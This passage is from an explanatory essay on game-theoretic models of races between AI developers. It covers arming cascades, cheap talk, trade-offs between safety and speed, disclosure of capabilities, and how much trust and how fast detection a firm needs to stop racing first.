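Suppose arming costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.05 and *h* is 1.2. The 5% of players with costs below 0.05 always arm. A player that expects only these to arm will also arm if its cost is below 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.1075, so 10.75% of players arm. Knowing this, players with costs up to 0.174 arm as well, and the share that arms then rises to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and, at the tenth step, 100%. Even a player with an arming cost of 0.9 arms, to protect itself from rivals that are nearly all arming for the same reason. If only one player in a thousand were a committed racer (μ = 0.001), everyone would still arm, but after thirty steps.

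A loss of *h* = 0.8 falls outside the 2004 model, since some players would rather suffer the loss than arm. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) covers this case for evenly spread arming costs. Each additional percentage point of armed rivals leads another *h* − μ points of players to arm. This was 1.15 points when *h* was 1.2, so each step was larger than the last. With *h* at 0.8 it is 0.75 points, so the steps shrink, and the armed share rises from 5% to 8.75% to 11.6% and levels off at 20%.

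| Loss from facing an armed rival unarmed, *h* | Final share that arms |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

Confidence can spread as well as doubt. With *h* at 0.8, the 20% of players with costs above 0.8 never arm, so the chance of facing an armed rival is at most 80%. At 80%, arming is worthwhile only for players with costs below 0.65. Once everyone knows that, it is worthwhile only below 0.54, then 0.45, and so on down to 0.2. Baliga and Sjöström call this a dovish cascade in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. It requires some players who would never arm, and the 2004 model has none.

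### What this does to the trust threshold

A player can decide whether to restrain by comparing its estimate of *p*, the chance that its rival restrains, with its trust threshold. In this game the threshold for a player with cost *c* is (*h* − *c*)/(*h* − μ). With *h* at 1.2, a player with a cost of 0.5 needs *p* to be at least 61%. It knows that 95% of its possible rivals would prefer mutual restraint, and it would restrain if it took that figure for *p*. But *p* is zero, because all those rivals have gone through the same reasoning and armed.

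So *p* depends on what the rival believes about the developer, unlike a fixed fact such as the number of chips the rival owns. This makes the problem harder, but it also means the developer can raise *p* by changing the rival's beliefs. Baliga and Sjöström note that the contagion needs distrust on both sides. Suppose one player's arming cost were publicly known to be at least 0.1075, as it is for 89% of players in the example. That player has only the 5% of committed racers to fear, so it can reasonably choose restraint, and its rival, knowing this, can do the same. Mutual arming is still possible, but it is no longer the only equilibrium.

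The same thing can happen in the payoff example with two AI developers, where a developer that puts the chance of disaster below about 17% is a committed racer. Suppose each developer's estimate is private and could lie anywhere from 10% to 60%. About 13% of developers would be committed racers, and the doubt they cause can raise the racing share to about 23%, where it can stop. If the estimates run only from 10% to 40%, 22% are committed racers and the racing share climbs to 38%, 53%, 76% and finally 100%. Published risk estimates might therefore matter to a rival even if it learned nothing new about the technology from them.

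### Why talk can help

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it requires no sacrifice and nobody can enforce it. An arms treaty with no court to enforce it is cheap talk, and so is a safety commitment that a company can drop without penalty. Such messages might be useless. Every type in the game, including a committed racer, wants its rival to hold back, so every type would send whatever message was most reassuring, and a message that every type sends carries no information.

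Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this. Players also want to know what their rival will do so that they can match it, and some types care about this much more than others. A committed racer doesn't care, since it will arm anyway. A player with a high arming cost cares mostly about keeping its rival from arming. The types in between, which find arming fairly cheap but would still prefer mutual restraint, gain the most from knowing what the rival will do. In the equilibrium, these "fairly tough" types say "Hawk", while the "normal" types with higher costs and the "very tough" types with lower costs both say "Dove".

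| | Rival says Hawk | Rival says Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Player says Hawk | Both restrain | Both arm |
| Player says Dove | Both arm | Normal types restrain, very tough types arm |

Two players that say Hawk can both hold back, because no player committed to racing would have said it. Such a very tough player says Dove, hoping to arm against a rival that trusts it. A normal player also says Dove, despite the risk of meeting a very tough one, because saying Hawk would lead it into more arms races. The talk works because fairly tough players say Hawk, which separates them from the normal players. Without that separation, fairly tough players would arm for fear of the very tough ones, and normal players would then arm for fear of the fairly tough ones.

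Solving the example's equations with *h* at 1.2 gives a population that is 21% very tough, 15% fairly tough and 64% normal. After both players say Dove, a normal player puts the chance that its rival will restrain at 75%, and no normal player has a threshold above 73%. Mutual restraint never happened without talk, but with talk it happens in 43% of encounters. In another 27%, a very tough player arms against a normal one that trusted it, and in the other 30% both arm. If committed racers were one in a thousand, mutual restraint would happen about 85% of the time, and Baliga and Sjöström proved that it approaches certainty as committed racers become rarer.

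In the example, this way of talking stops working once committed racers exceed about 8% of players, because the equations then have no solution. Talk also doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would arm even if it were sure of the other's restraint. It doesn't solve Schelling's problem of false alarms either, which comes from a faulty warning system rather than doubt about what the other side wants. Even where talk works, committed racers will sometimes exploit a trusting rival. Preventing this would require them to reveal themselves, which they have no reason to do.

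Baliga and Sjöström match the three kinds of talker to historical cases. Churchill's offer of a "naval holiday" for 1913 was sincerely dovish, but Germany took a hawkish line and the arms race went ahead. In 1935 Hitler signed an accord limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, without meaning to keep it. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases show that leaders talk in all three ways, but they are weak evidence for the equilibrium in which two hawkish statements lead to restraint, while one hawkish and one dovish statement lead to an arms race. Both rivals would need to interpret the statements this way. There is also always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

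### Third parties who provoke

An outsider's public statements can make the doubt worse. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of provocation, an extremist in one country knows how its leader feels about arming, and everyone knows that the extremist wants the leader to arm. The extremist can only speak, and benefits from speaking only if the leader is a waverer, who would show restraint if left alone but would arm if the other country seemed likely to. The other country knows this, so when it hears a provocation, it expects the waverer to arm and arms too. The waverer expects this response and therefore arms. Baliga and Sjöström offer Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to spark the Second Intifada, as a possible example.

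The extremist's silence also does harm, because the other country learns from it that the leader is not a waverer, one of the types most likely to keep the peace. The leader may already be so hawkish that provocation would be pointless. Both countries therefore arm more often than they would if the extremist didn't exist, whether or not the extremist speaks. Neither country can safely ignore a provocation on its own, because the other will react to it.

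A pacifist who always wants calm has no such power in this game. Everyone expects the pacifist to send the soothing message whatever the leader is like, so the other side learns nothing from it.

An investor or former employee known to favor racing could play the extremist's part by announcing that a developer will never slow down. The announcement might set off a race even if the rival knew the person's motive, provided the rival believed that the person knew the developer's leaders well. If the rival thinks the speaker might be uninformed, silence is less alarming, but informed speakers then provoke more often.

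### How much depends on the assumptions

Arming spreads from 5% of players to everyone only if each step adds enough players to trigger the next. Suppose 5% of players still have costs below 0.05, but nearly everyone else has a cost of at least 0.5. The committed racers make arming worthwhile for players with costs up to 0.1075, but hardly any others have costs that low, so the spread can stop at once. Kydd's 1997 model has no contagion for the same reason, since it includes only greedy states and states that seek security. Baliga and Sjöström also show that restraint can survive if nearly all players have costs close to one known figure. The danger is greatest when players know little about each other's payoffs. That may well be true of rival AI developers, though nobody has measured how their costs and fears are distributed.

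Baliga and Sjöström also assume that a player can't infer anything about its rival's type from its own. In the earlier lottery example, however, a developer's own caution was weak evidence that its rival was cautious too. Such a link isn't necessarily reassuring. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showing that strong correlation between types can also leave only one equilibrium.

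Another assumption is that the best reply to a rival that races is to race too. In a game of chicken, the best reply to an aggressive rival is to back down, so fear of one makes a player more restrained. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that fear makes players more aggressive in their bargaining game when conflict does the players little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise the game resembles chicken. A developer might prefer to be left behind if it thought a second racer would make disaster much more likely, and doubt about its rival would then make it more restrained.

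The players also choose only once, between arming fully and not arming at all. Real developers decide again every few months, so one that isn't sure of its rival can start with a small act of restraint, as Jervis advised. Delaying a single training run risks much less than *h*. The one-shot model fits best where a single decision could settle the contest, or where a developer wouldn't find out that its rival had raced until it was too late to respond.

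People also may not follow the argument through ten steps, let alone thirty. Schelling doubted that they have the "intellectual stamina" for long chains of guesses about guesses. In the example, players who stopped after four steps would leave three-quarters of the population unarmed. Experiments on pre-emptive attack can test how far people actually go. But a race could spread without deep reasoning if players reacted to what they saw. If 5% of firms race this year, the most nervous of the others may join them next year, and that would worry the next most nervous the year after.

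## Race models in which teams trade safety for speed

Each player in the arming game either arms or holds back. A developer can also stay in the race but drop some of its testing to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled this choice, and several later models of AI races build on it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

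In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *K*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. If the winner chose 0.6, the chance of disaster is 40%.

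A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity can't exceed 1 in the model, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory.

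Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That seldom makes up for being the weaker team if *K* is 10, but if *K* is 0.1, a weaker team that drops every precaution always beats a stronger team that takes full precautions.

### How a lead pays for safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.7 to the laggard, compared with 0.5 for letting the leader win, so the laggard would overtake.

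More generally, a laggard facing a leader with safety *s* can win only if its own safety is below *s* minus the lead. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays whenever *s* − lead is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which rearranges to *s* > lead/*e*. A leader that wants to stay in front can't be any safer than this, so

leader's safety = lead / enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The laggard chooses 0.3, which brings its score level with the leader's, so the leader would lose the race if it took any more care. Halving the lead to 0.15 halves the leader's safety to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster to 70%. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions at all.

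Nobody in this example is reckless. Both teams want to avoid a disaster, and each knows that the other does too.

Bova and colleagues studied one way to reduce enmity, in which every firm pledges to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner had to give half its profits to causes that all the firms valued as highly as their own earnings, an enmity of 0.8 would in effect fall to 0.4. A leader 0.3 ahead would then raise its safety from 0.375 to 0.75. Firms probably value donations less than earnings, which would make the effect smaller.

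### Why knowing more raised the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared this race with two in which the teams know less. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and in the other, no team knows even its own. They thought the second case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was.

If neither of two teams knows anything, both choose the same safety level, *K*/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. If each knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by 1 + *e*, again up to 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas then give these chances of disaster for two teams:

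| Enmity | Highest capability, *K* | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest in every case when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team in that position has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety would add little to that chance while making its victory more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety.

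When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful and only weak ones trade safety for speed. The winner is then dangerous only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/*K*². When capabilities are public, the winner is dangerous if the two teams are close in capability, which becomes less likely only as 1/*K*. Publishing capabilities therefore does more harm as *K* grows.

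When enmity is 0.5 and *K* is small, publishing the teams' capabilities makes the race safer instead. For example, if *K* is 1 and both teams know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the leader is far enough ahead to choose full safety. If the leader knows only its own capability of 0.9, it chooses a safety level of 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information where *K* and enmity are low and to keep it private where they are high, though they noted that secrecy could make it harder to build trust. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made the practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

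### Far apart or close together

One of the results didn't fully hold up. In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states for a powerful and dangerous military technology. A state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score)),

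where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck reduces the incentive to cut corners. In the original model, two states that know they are exactly level take no precautions. When luck is added, the gain from a little more speed balances the added danger at a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity). If enmity is 0.9, both states choose full safety until *m* reaches about 2.2, and their safety then falls to 0.44 when *m* is 5 and 0.22 when it is 10.

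Revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, because the laggard has little to gain by gambling and the leader has room to be careful. If they are close, it leads them to neglect safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so in less decisive races publishing capabilities is safer than leaving each state to know only its own. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, publishing them is more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues had found. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and *K* at 1.44, publishing becomes the more dangerous option when *m* is about 6. Even beyond that point it may add little danger, since the original formulas, which describe the limit without luck, put the risk at about 49% in both cases for these values. Emery-Xu and colleagues agreed with the earlier paper that states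 are at least as safe if they don't know even their own capability.

The case for disclosure therefore depends on whether a small lead reliably wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that it usually doesn't early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, but that it may towards the end. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work accurately. It spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues had calculated was improbable. The war had also become more desperate by then, so this history doesn't show how much of the change was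 due to decisiveness and how much to enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss cases in which rivals misjudged or discovered the gap between them. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing long-range missiles, but he didn't back it up. The US Air Force believed it was behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Sputnik's launch in October 1957 revealed a real Soviet capability, and the United States, which was close behind, launched its own satellite four months later. But the satellite race carried little risk of a disaster for both sides, so it is a weak test of whether states that know they are close will take safety risks.

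The original model also assumed that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, the race becomes riskier overall. A state that takes care still bears all the lost speed itself, but its rival now shares the benefit, which tempts both to take less care. Weaker states also have a reason to take more care, because their choices affect the risk even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the temptation to take less has the larger effect. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warned readers not to rely too much on any one model, including their own.

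Giving a rival one's research differs from telling it how capable one is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three competing labs during a period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace without the rule, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, level teams are the most dangerous because either can still pull ahead by cutting corners, whereas Gan's labs stay level whatever they do if they all publish their findings. The 18- and 69-month figures come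 from an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals.

### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either race or pause. They replaced the continuous scale of safety with two levels, 0.85 for racing and 1 for pausing, and let a disaster be worse than losing. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −*C*. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If the winner's advantage is 1 and *C* is 0, a disaster is no worse than losing.

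Their chance of winning follows Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, written in terms of uncertainty instead of decisiveness. The table shows which values of *C* produce each kind of race, using the threshold formulas in their appendix with *m* set to 10 and the winner's advantage set to 1.

| Leader's capability lead | Both race | Trust game | Laggard races alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
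| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The trust game is an assurance game, and it disappears when one state's lead is wide enough. With a lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy, so it will pause even against a racing laggard once *C* passes 1.4. The laggard would have only a 12% chance unless it raced alone, so it will not pause until *C* reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader prefers to pause even though it knows the laggard will race.

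That region shrinks when losing matters less to the states. If the winner's advantage is 0.5, the laggard races alone only when *C* is between 0.2 and 1.3. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races between states, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial rival doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

A smaller winner's advantage also favours restraint between level states. When it falls from 1 to 0.7, the trust game starts at 0.8 instead of 1.6, and mutual pausing starts at 5.9 instead of 8.9. More luck has a similar effect. With *m* at 5 and the winner's advantage back at 1, the trust game starts at 0.8 and mutual pausing at 2.2.

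The assumed 15% risk from racing matters a great deal, because it enters the calculation twice. It sets the chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and it also sets how much speed that state gains by racing. These are the results for two level states if the risk changes, again with *m* at 10 and the winner's advantage at 1:

| Risk from racing | Speed gained by racing | Both race | Trust game | Both pause |
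|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | below 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | above 5.2 |
| 15% | 0.15 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.30 | below 0.6 | 0.6 to 21.3 | above 21.3 |
| 30% | 0.15 | below 0.3 | 0.3 to 3.1 | above 3.1 |

If greater risk brings greater speed, doubling the risk from 15% to 30% makes mutual restraint easier to sustain but makes it much harder to pause while a rival races. If greater risk brings no extra speed, the doubling makes both kinds of restraint easier. The 15% figure comes from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, but their answers provide little evidence of how much speed a state gains by accepting such a risk.

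When both states pause in this model, one of them also still wins the race, but does so safely. The results therefore describe careful development better than a moratorium that ends the contest. If the winner's advantage is 1, evenly matched states that both pause can expect only 0.5 each.

### How many teams are racing

More competitors usually make these races more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' public case, with enmity at 1 and *K* at 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%, because the two strongest teams are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and *K* is large. With enmity at 0.5 and *K* at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the strongest of five is less likely to be weak enough to trade safety for speed.

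In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and existential risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, every firm races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

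In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. A company that warns about AGI while hurrying to build it may therefore be neither reckless nor insincere. It might gladly accept a rule that slowed everyone, and a rival that inferred its aims from its racing would misjudge it.

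A policy of giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

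### What every team is assumed to know

These models are little help in judging whether a developer should fear a reckless rival, because the teams in them already know what their rivals want. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team has the same, commonly known enmity, so a team may be unsure how strong its rival is but knows how the rival would weigh victory against disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues class their work as a study of uncertainty about capabilities, separate from work on uncertain costs of conflict or misread intentions. In one extension, they let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and a democracy then takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than against another democracy. But a company can't see how much another company fears a disaster as easily as a state can usually see what kind of government its rival has.

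Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs about it for later work. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds that teams in a single-move race like Armstrong and colleagues' cannot watch one another and coordinate during the race.

Uncertainty about the laggard's enmity, which the two-team race leaves out, could change how much safety the leader should choose. Suppose the leader has an enmity of 1, knows it is 0.3 ahead and must choose its safety level first, without knowing whether the laggard's enmity is 0.2 or 1. The milder laggard would let the leader win even at full safety, while the more hostile one would overtake it at any safety level above 0.3. If the leader chooses 0.3, it wins against either laggard and its expected payoff is 0.3. If it chooses full safety, its payoff is 1 against the milder laggard and 0 against the hostile one, whose success it regards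 as no better than a disaster. It should therefore choose full safety if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the laggard is the milder one.

A leader that planned for the worst would choose a safety level of 0.3, which would result in a 70% chance of disaster against either laggard. If the leader chose full safety, the chance of disaster would be zero against the milder laggard and about 30% against the hostile one, which would win with a safety level just under 0.7. Publishing both teams' capabilities would confirm the lead of 0.3, but the leader would still not know which laggard it faced.

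## How much trust the first to stop needs

Real developers, unlike the teams in a single-move race, can watch each other, even if they learn of a change months late, so a firm that stops may lead its rival to stop too. In July 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh worked out, in *Racing to Ruin*, how much a firm would have to trust its rival before stopping first. The paper opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

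### A hazard that both firms share

In the model, two identical firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit grows as its own technology advances and shrinks as its rival's does. While either firm is advancing, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard depends only on the frontier, so a second firm close behind the leader adds no danger. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over, and each keeps earning from what it has built. It is as if disaster struck at some unknown level of technology, and firms that stopped below that level were safe.

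A firm deciding whether to go a little further compares two rates. Suppose advancing raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year. If the hazard is 0.3 a year, the extra profit is worth the danger, and the firm wants to go on whatever its rival does. If the hazard is 0.6, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. The race becomes an assurance game once the hazard passes 0.5. (Years are only a convenient unit here. The model works the same way if all the rates are per month or per decade.)

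### Why racing ends if each firm can see the other

Suppose first that each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and that both are known to be rational, meaning that they have these payoffs and act on them. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the frontier then never passes a ceiling, the point at which the hazard equals what a firm gains by advancing alongside an equally advanced rival.

The proof uses backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Suppose the race has reached the ceiling and one firm has already stopped. The other is the only remaining source of danger, and a further advance isn't worth the risk, so it stops. Now suppose both firms are still going at the ceiling. Each can predict that if it stops, its rival will see this, realise that it is the last one running and stop too. Stopping therefore brings safety and leaves the two firms level. Even in the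 best case for going on, where the rival stands still, the extra profit wouldn't justify the danger, so both firms stop. The same reasoning works for more than two firms, because each firm that stops leaves one fewer running, until the last has no reason to continue.

Waiting until the ceiling to stop may still be dangerous. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and grows at a rate of 0.4 a year, while each firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 0.5 and cuts its rival's at 0.25. The firms race for four years, until the hazard reaches 0.5, with a 63% chance of disaster by then. When both advance, each firm's profit grows at only 0.25, because its rival's progress cancels half the gain. If the two firms could commit to stopping on the same date, they would therefore stop when the hazard reached 0.25, after about 2.3 years and with a 31% chance of disaster.

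Without a binding agreement, the firms couldn't both stop at 2.3 years. If one did, the other would see it and profit by going on alone, since the hazard would still be below 0.5. So the firms can stop at the same moment only at the ceiling. In some versions of the model, one firm stops earlier and accepts second place while the other goes further, but the frontier always gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started. In an example where the firms compete for shares of a prize, the formulas give a lower limit of about 1.9 years and a ceiling of about 3.5. In the four-year example the two limits coincide, so four years is the only possible outcome.

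### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then added a detection lag of random length. With a detection rate of 0.5 a year, a firm learns that its rival has stopped an average of two years after it stops. The news is never false, but a lack of news is only weak evidence that the rival is still going, because the rival may have stopped without being detected yet.

The main example begins once the race has reached the point where both firms would like to stop. The hazard stays at 1 a year, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving one year of racing. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25 a year. Each firm discounts future profit at 0.1 a year. The value of a course of action, measured in years of current profit, is 1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth in profit).

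| What happens | Hazard | Growth in the firm's profit | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 0 | 0 | 1/0.1 = 10 |
| Both race forever | 1 | 0.25 | 1/0.85 = 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 1 | −0.25 | 1/1.35 = 0.74 |

A firm that stops first starts on the path worth 0.74. If its rival finds out in time and stops too, the danger ends. With a detection rate of ω, the value of stopping first is

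0.74 + (10 − 0.74) × ω/(ω + 1.35).

The fraction allows for everything that could spoil the result before the news arrives: discounting (0.1), disaster (1) and the rival's continuing erosion of the firm's profit (0.25). When ω is 0.5, stopping first is worth 3.24, far more than the 1.18 from racing forever. The two values are equal when ω is 1/15. In general, the critical rate is

discount rate × own gain / (hazard − own gain + erosion),

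which here is 0.05/0.75.

If news travels more slowly than this, endless racing can be an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping alone. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes ruin possible but not inevitable. If news travels faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

A rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 years in a race where disaster takes one year on average, so a firm that stops has only a 1 in 16 chance that its rival will notice before the disaster. Even then, stopping is just about worth it, because safety is worth so much more than racing. In this example, if two firms trust each other, the delay in noticing would have to be extremely long to justify racing.

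Better information doesn't guarantee a quick end to the race, though. Each firm would prefer to stop second, since the one that keeps going gains ground until it learns that the other has stopped. The August 2026 revision of *Racing to Ruin* describes the result as a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm whose rival has just stopped has an expected payoff of 5.45 if it races until it learns of the stop, compared with 3.24 for a firm that stops first. At a rate of 10, the payoffs are 9.53 and 8.90, so a firm gains much less by holding out.

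Fudenberg and Koh proved that when news is fast enough, the average distance the firms race past the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the news lag. Their guarantee is loose. With an average lag of one week, it still allows an average of up to five months of extra racing, which at this hazard could mean up to a one in three chance of disaster.

### Stopping first and stopping together

So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Now suppose that each firm is independently rational with probability *p*, and is otherwise a committed racer, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "crazy type". A rational firm stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped, because continuing alone is no longer worth the danger.

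At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm that stops first gets 3.24 if its rival is rational and 0.74 if it is a committed racer. Racing forever would give it 1.18. By stopping first, it therefore stands to gain 2.07 or lose 0.44, and stopping is worthwhile if

*p*/(1 − *p*) ≥ 0.44/2.07 = 0.21.

This is the same comparison of gains and losses as in the one-shot trust threshold, but the payoffs now come from a race that unfolds over time.

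Less trust is enough if both firms expect rational firms to stop on the same date. A firm that stops on that date gets 10 against a rational rival and 0.74 against a committed racer. If it instead races until it hears that its rival has stopped, it gets 5.45 against a rational rival and 1.18 against a committed racer. Stopping on the date therefore gains 4.55 in the first case and loses 0.44 in the second, so it is worthwhile if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55, or about 0.096.

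Odds of 0.21 and 0.096 convert to probabilities of about 17% and 9% (the odds divided by one plus the odds). These percentages aren't estimates for real firms, because nobody measured the rates behind them. The percentages are low because a committed racer eventually causes the disaster whatever the other firm does. A firm that stops while its rival is a committed racer gives up only 0.44, or about five months of current profit, for a chance at safety worth ten years of that profit.

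With *p* below 9%, every equilibrium ends in ruin, even if both firms are rational. From 9% to 17%, rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. A firm in this range would stop on an agreed date but wouldn't stop first. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (0.21/odds)², which is 24% when *p* is 30% and 4% when it is 50%. Just above 17%, this limit is close to 100%, so there is almost no guarantee that the firms will stop.

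In Baliga and Sjöström's arming game, a 5% share of committed racers could be enough to make everyone arm. In this model, rational firms can stop even when more than four in five possible rivals are committed racers. Part of the difference comes from the size of the payoffs, and part from being able to see a rival stop. A player in the arming game had to guess what its rival had guessed about it. In this model, committed racers never stop, and nobody can fake or undo a stop. A rational firm that learns that its rival has stopped will therefore stop too, whatever it believed before. The first firm to stop doesn't need to have earned its rival's trust, as long as the news arrives in time.

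With instant detection, stopping first against a rational rival would be worth 10, which is 8.82 more than racing forever. The required odds that the rival is rational would fall to 0.44/8.82, or about 0.049, a probability of about 5%. Monitoring can't lower the threshold any further, because a firm that stops against a committed racer loses 0.44 however good its information is.

### How faster detection can hurt

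Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, but it can make it harder for two firms to stop together. A firm that ignores the agreed date and waits for proof that its rival has stopped prolongs the hazard unnecessarily during the detection lag, and this is its only loss from waiting, so a shorter lag means a smaller loss. Against a rational rival, the firm loses 4.55 by waiting at a detection rate of 0.5, 1.92 at a rate of 2 and 0.47 at a rate of 10. Waiting saves it 0.44 against a committed racer at all three rates.

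Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these thresholds for the probability that the rival is rational:

| Detection rate per year | Average lag | Needed to stop first | Needed to stop together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 68% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 30% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 year | 11% | 12% |
| 2 | 6 months | 8% | 18% |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 5% | 48% |

(At rates below 0.25, the tempting way to cheat is to stop slightly late instead of waiting for proof. Detection speed doesn't affect that temptation, so the last column stays at 7%.)

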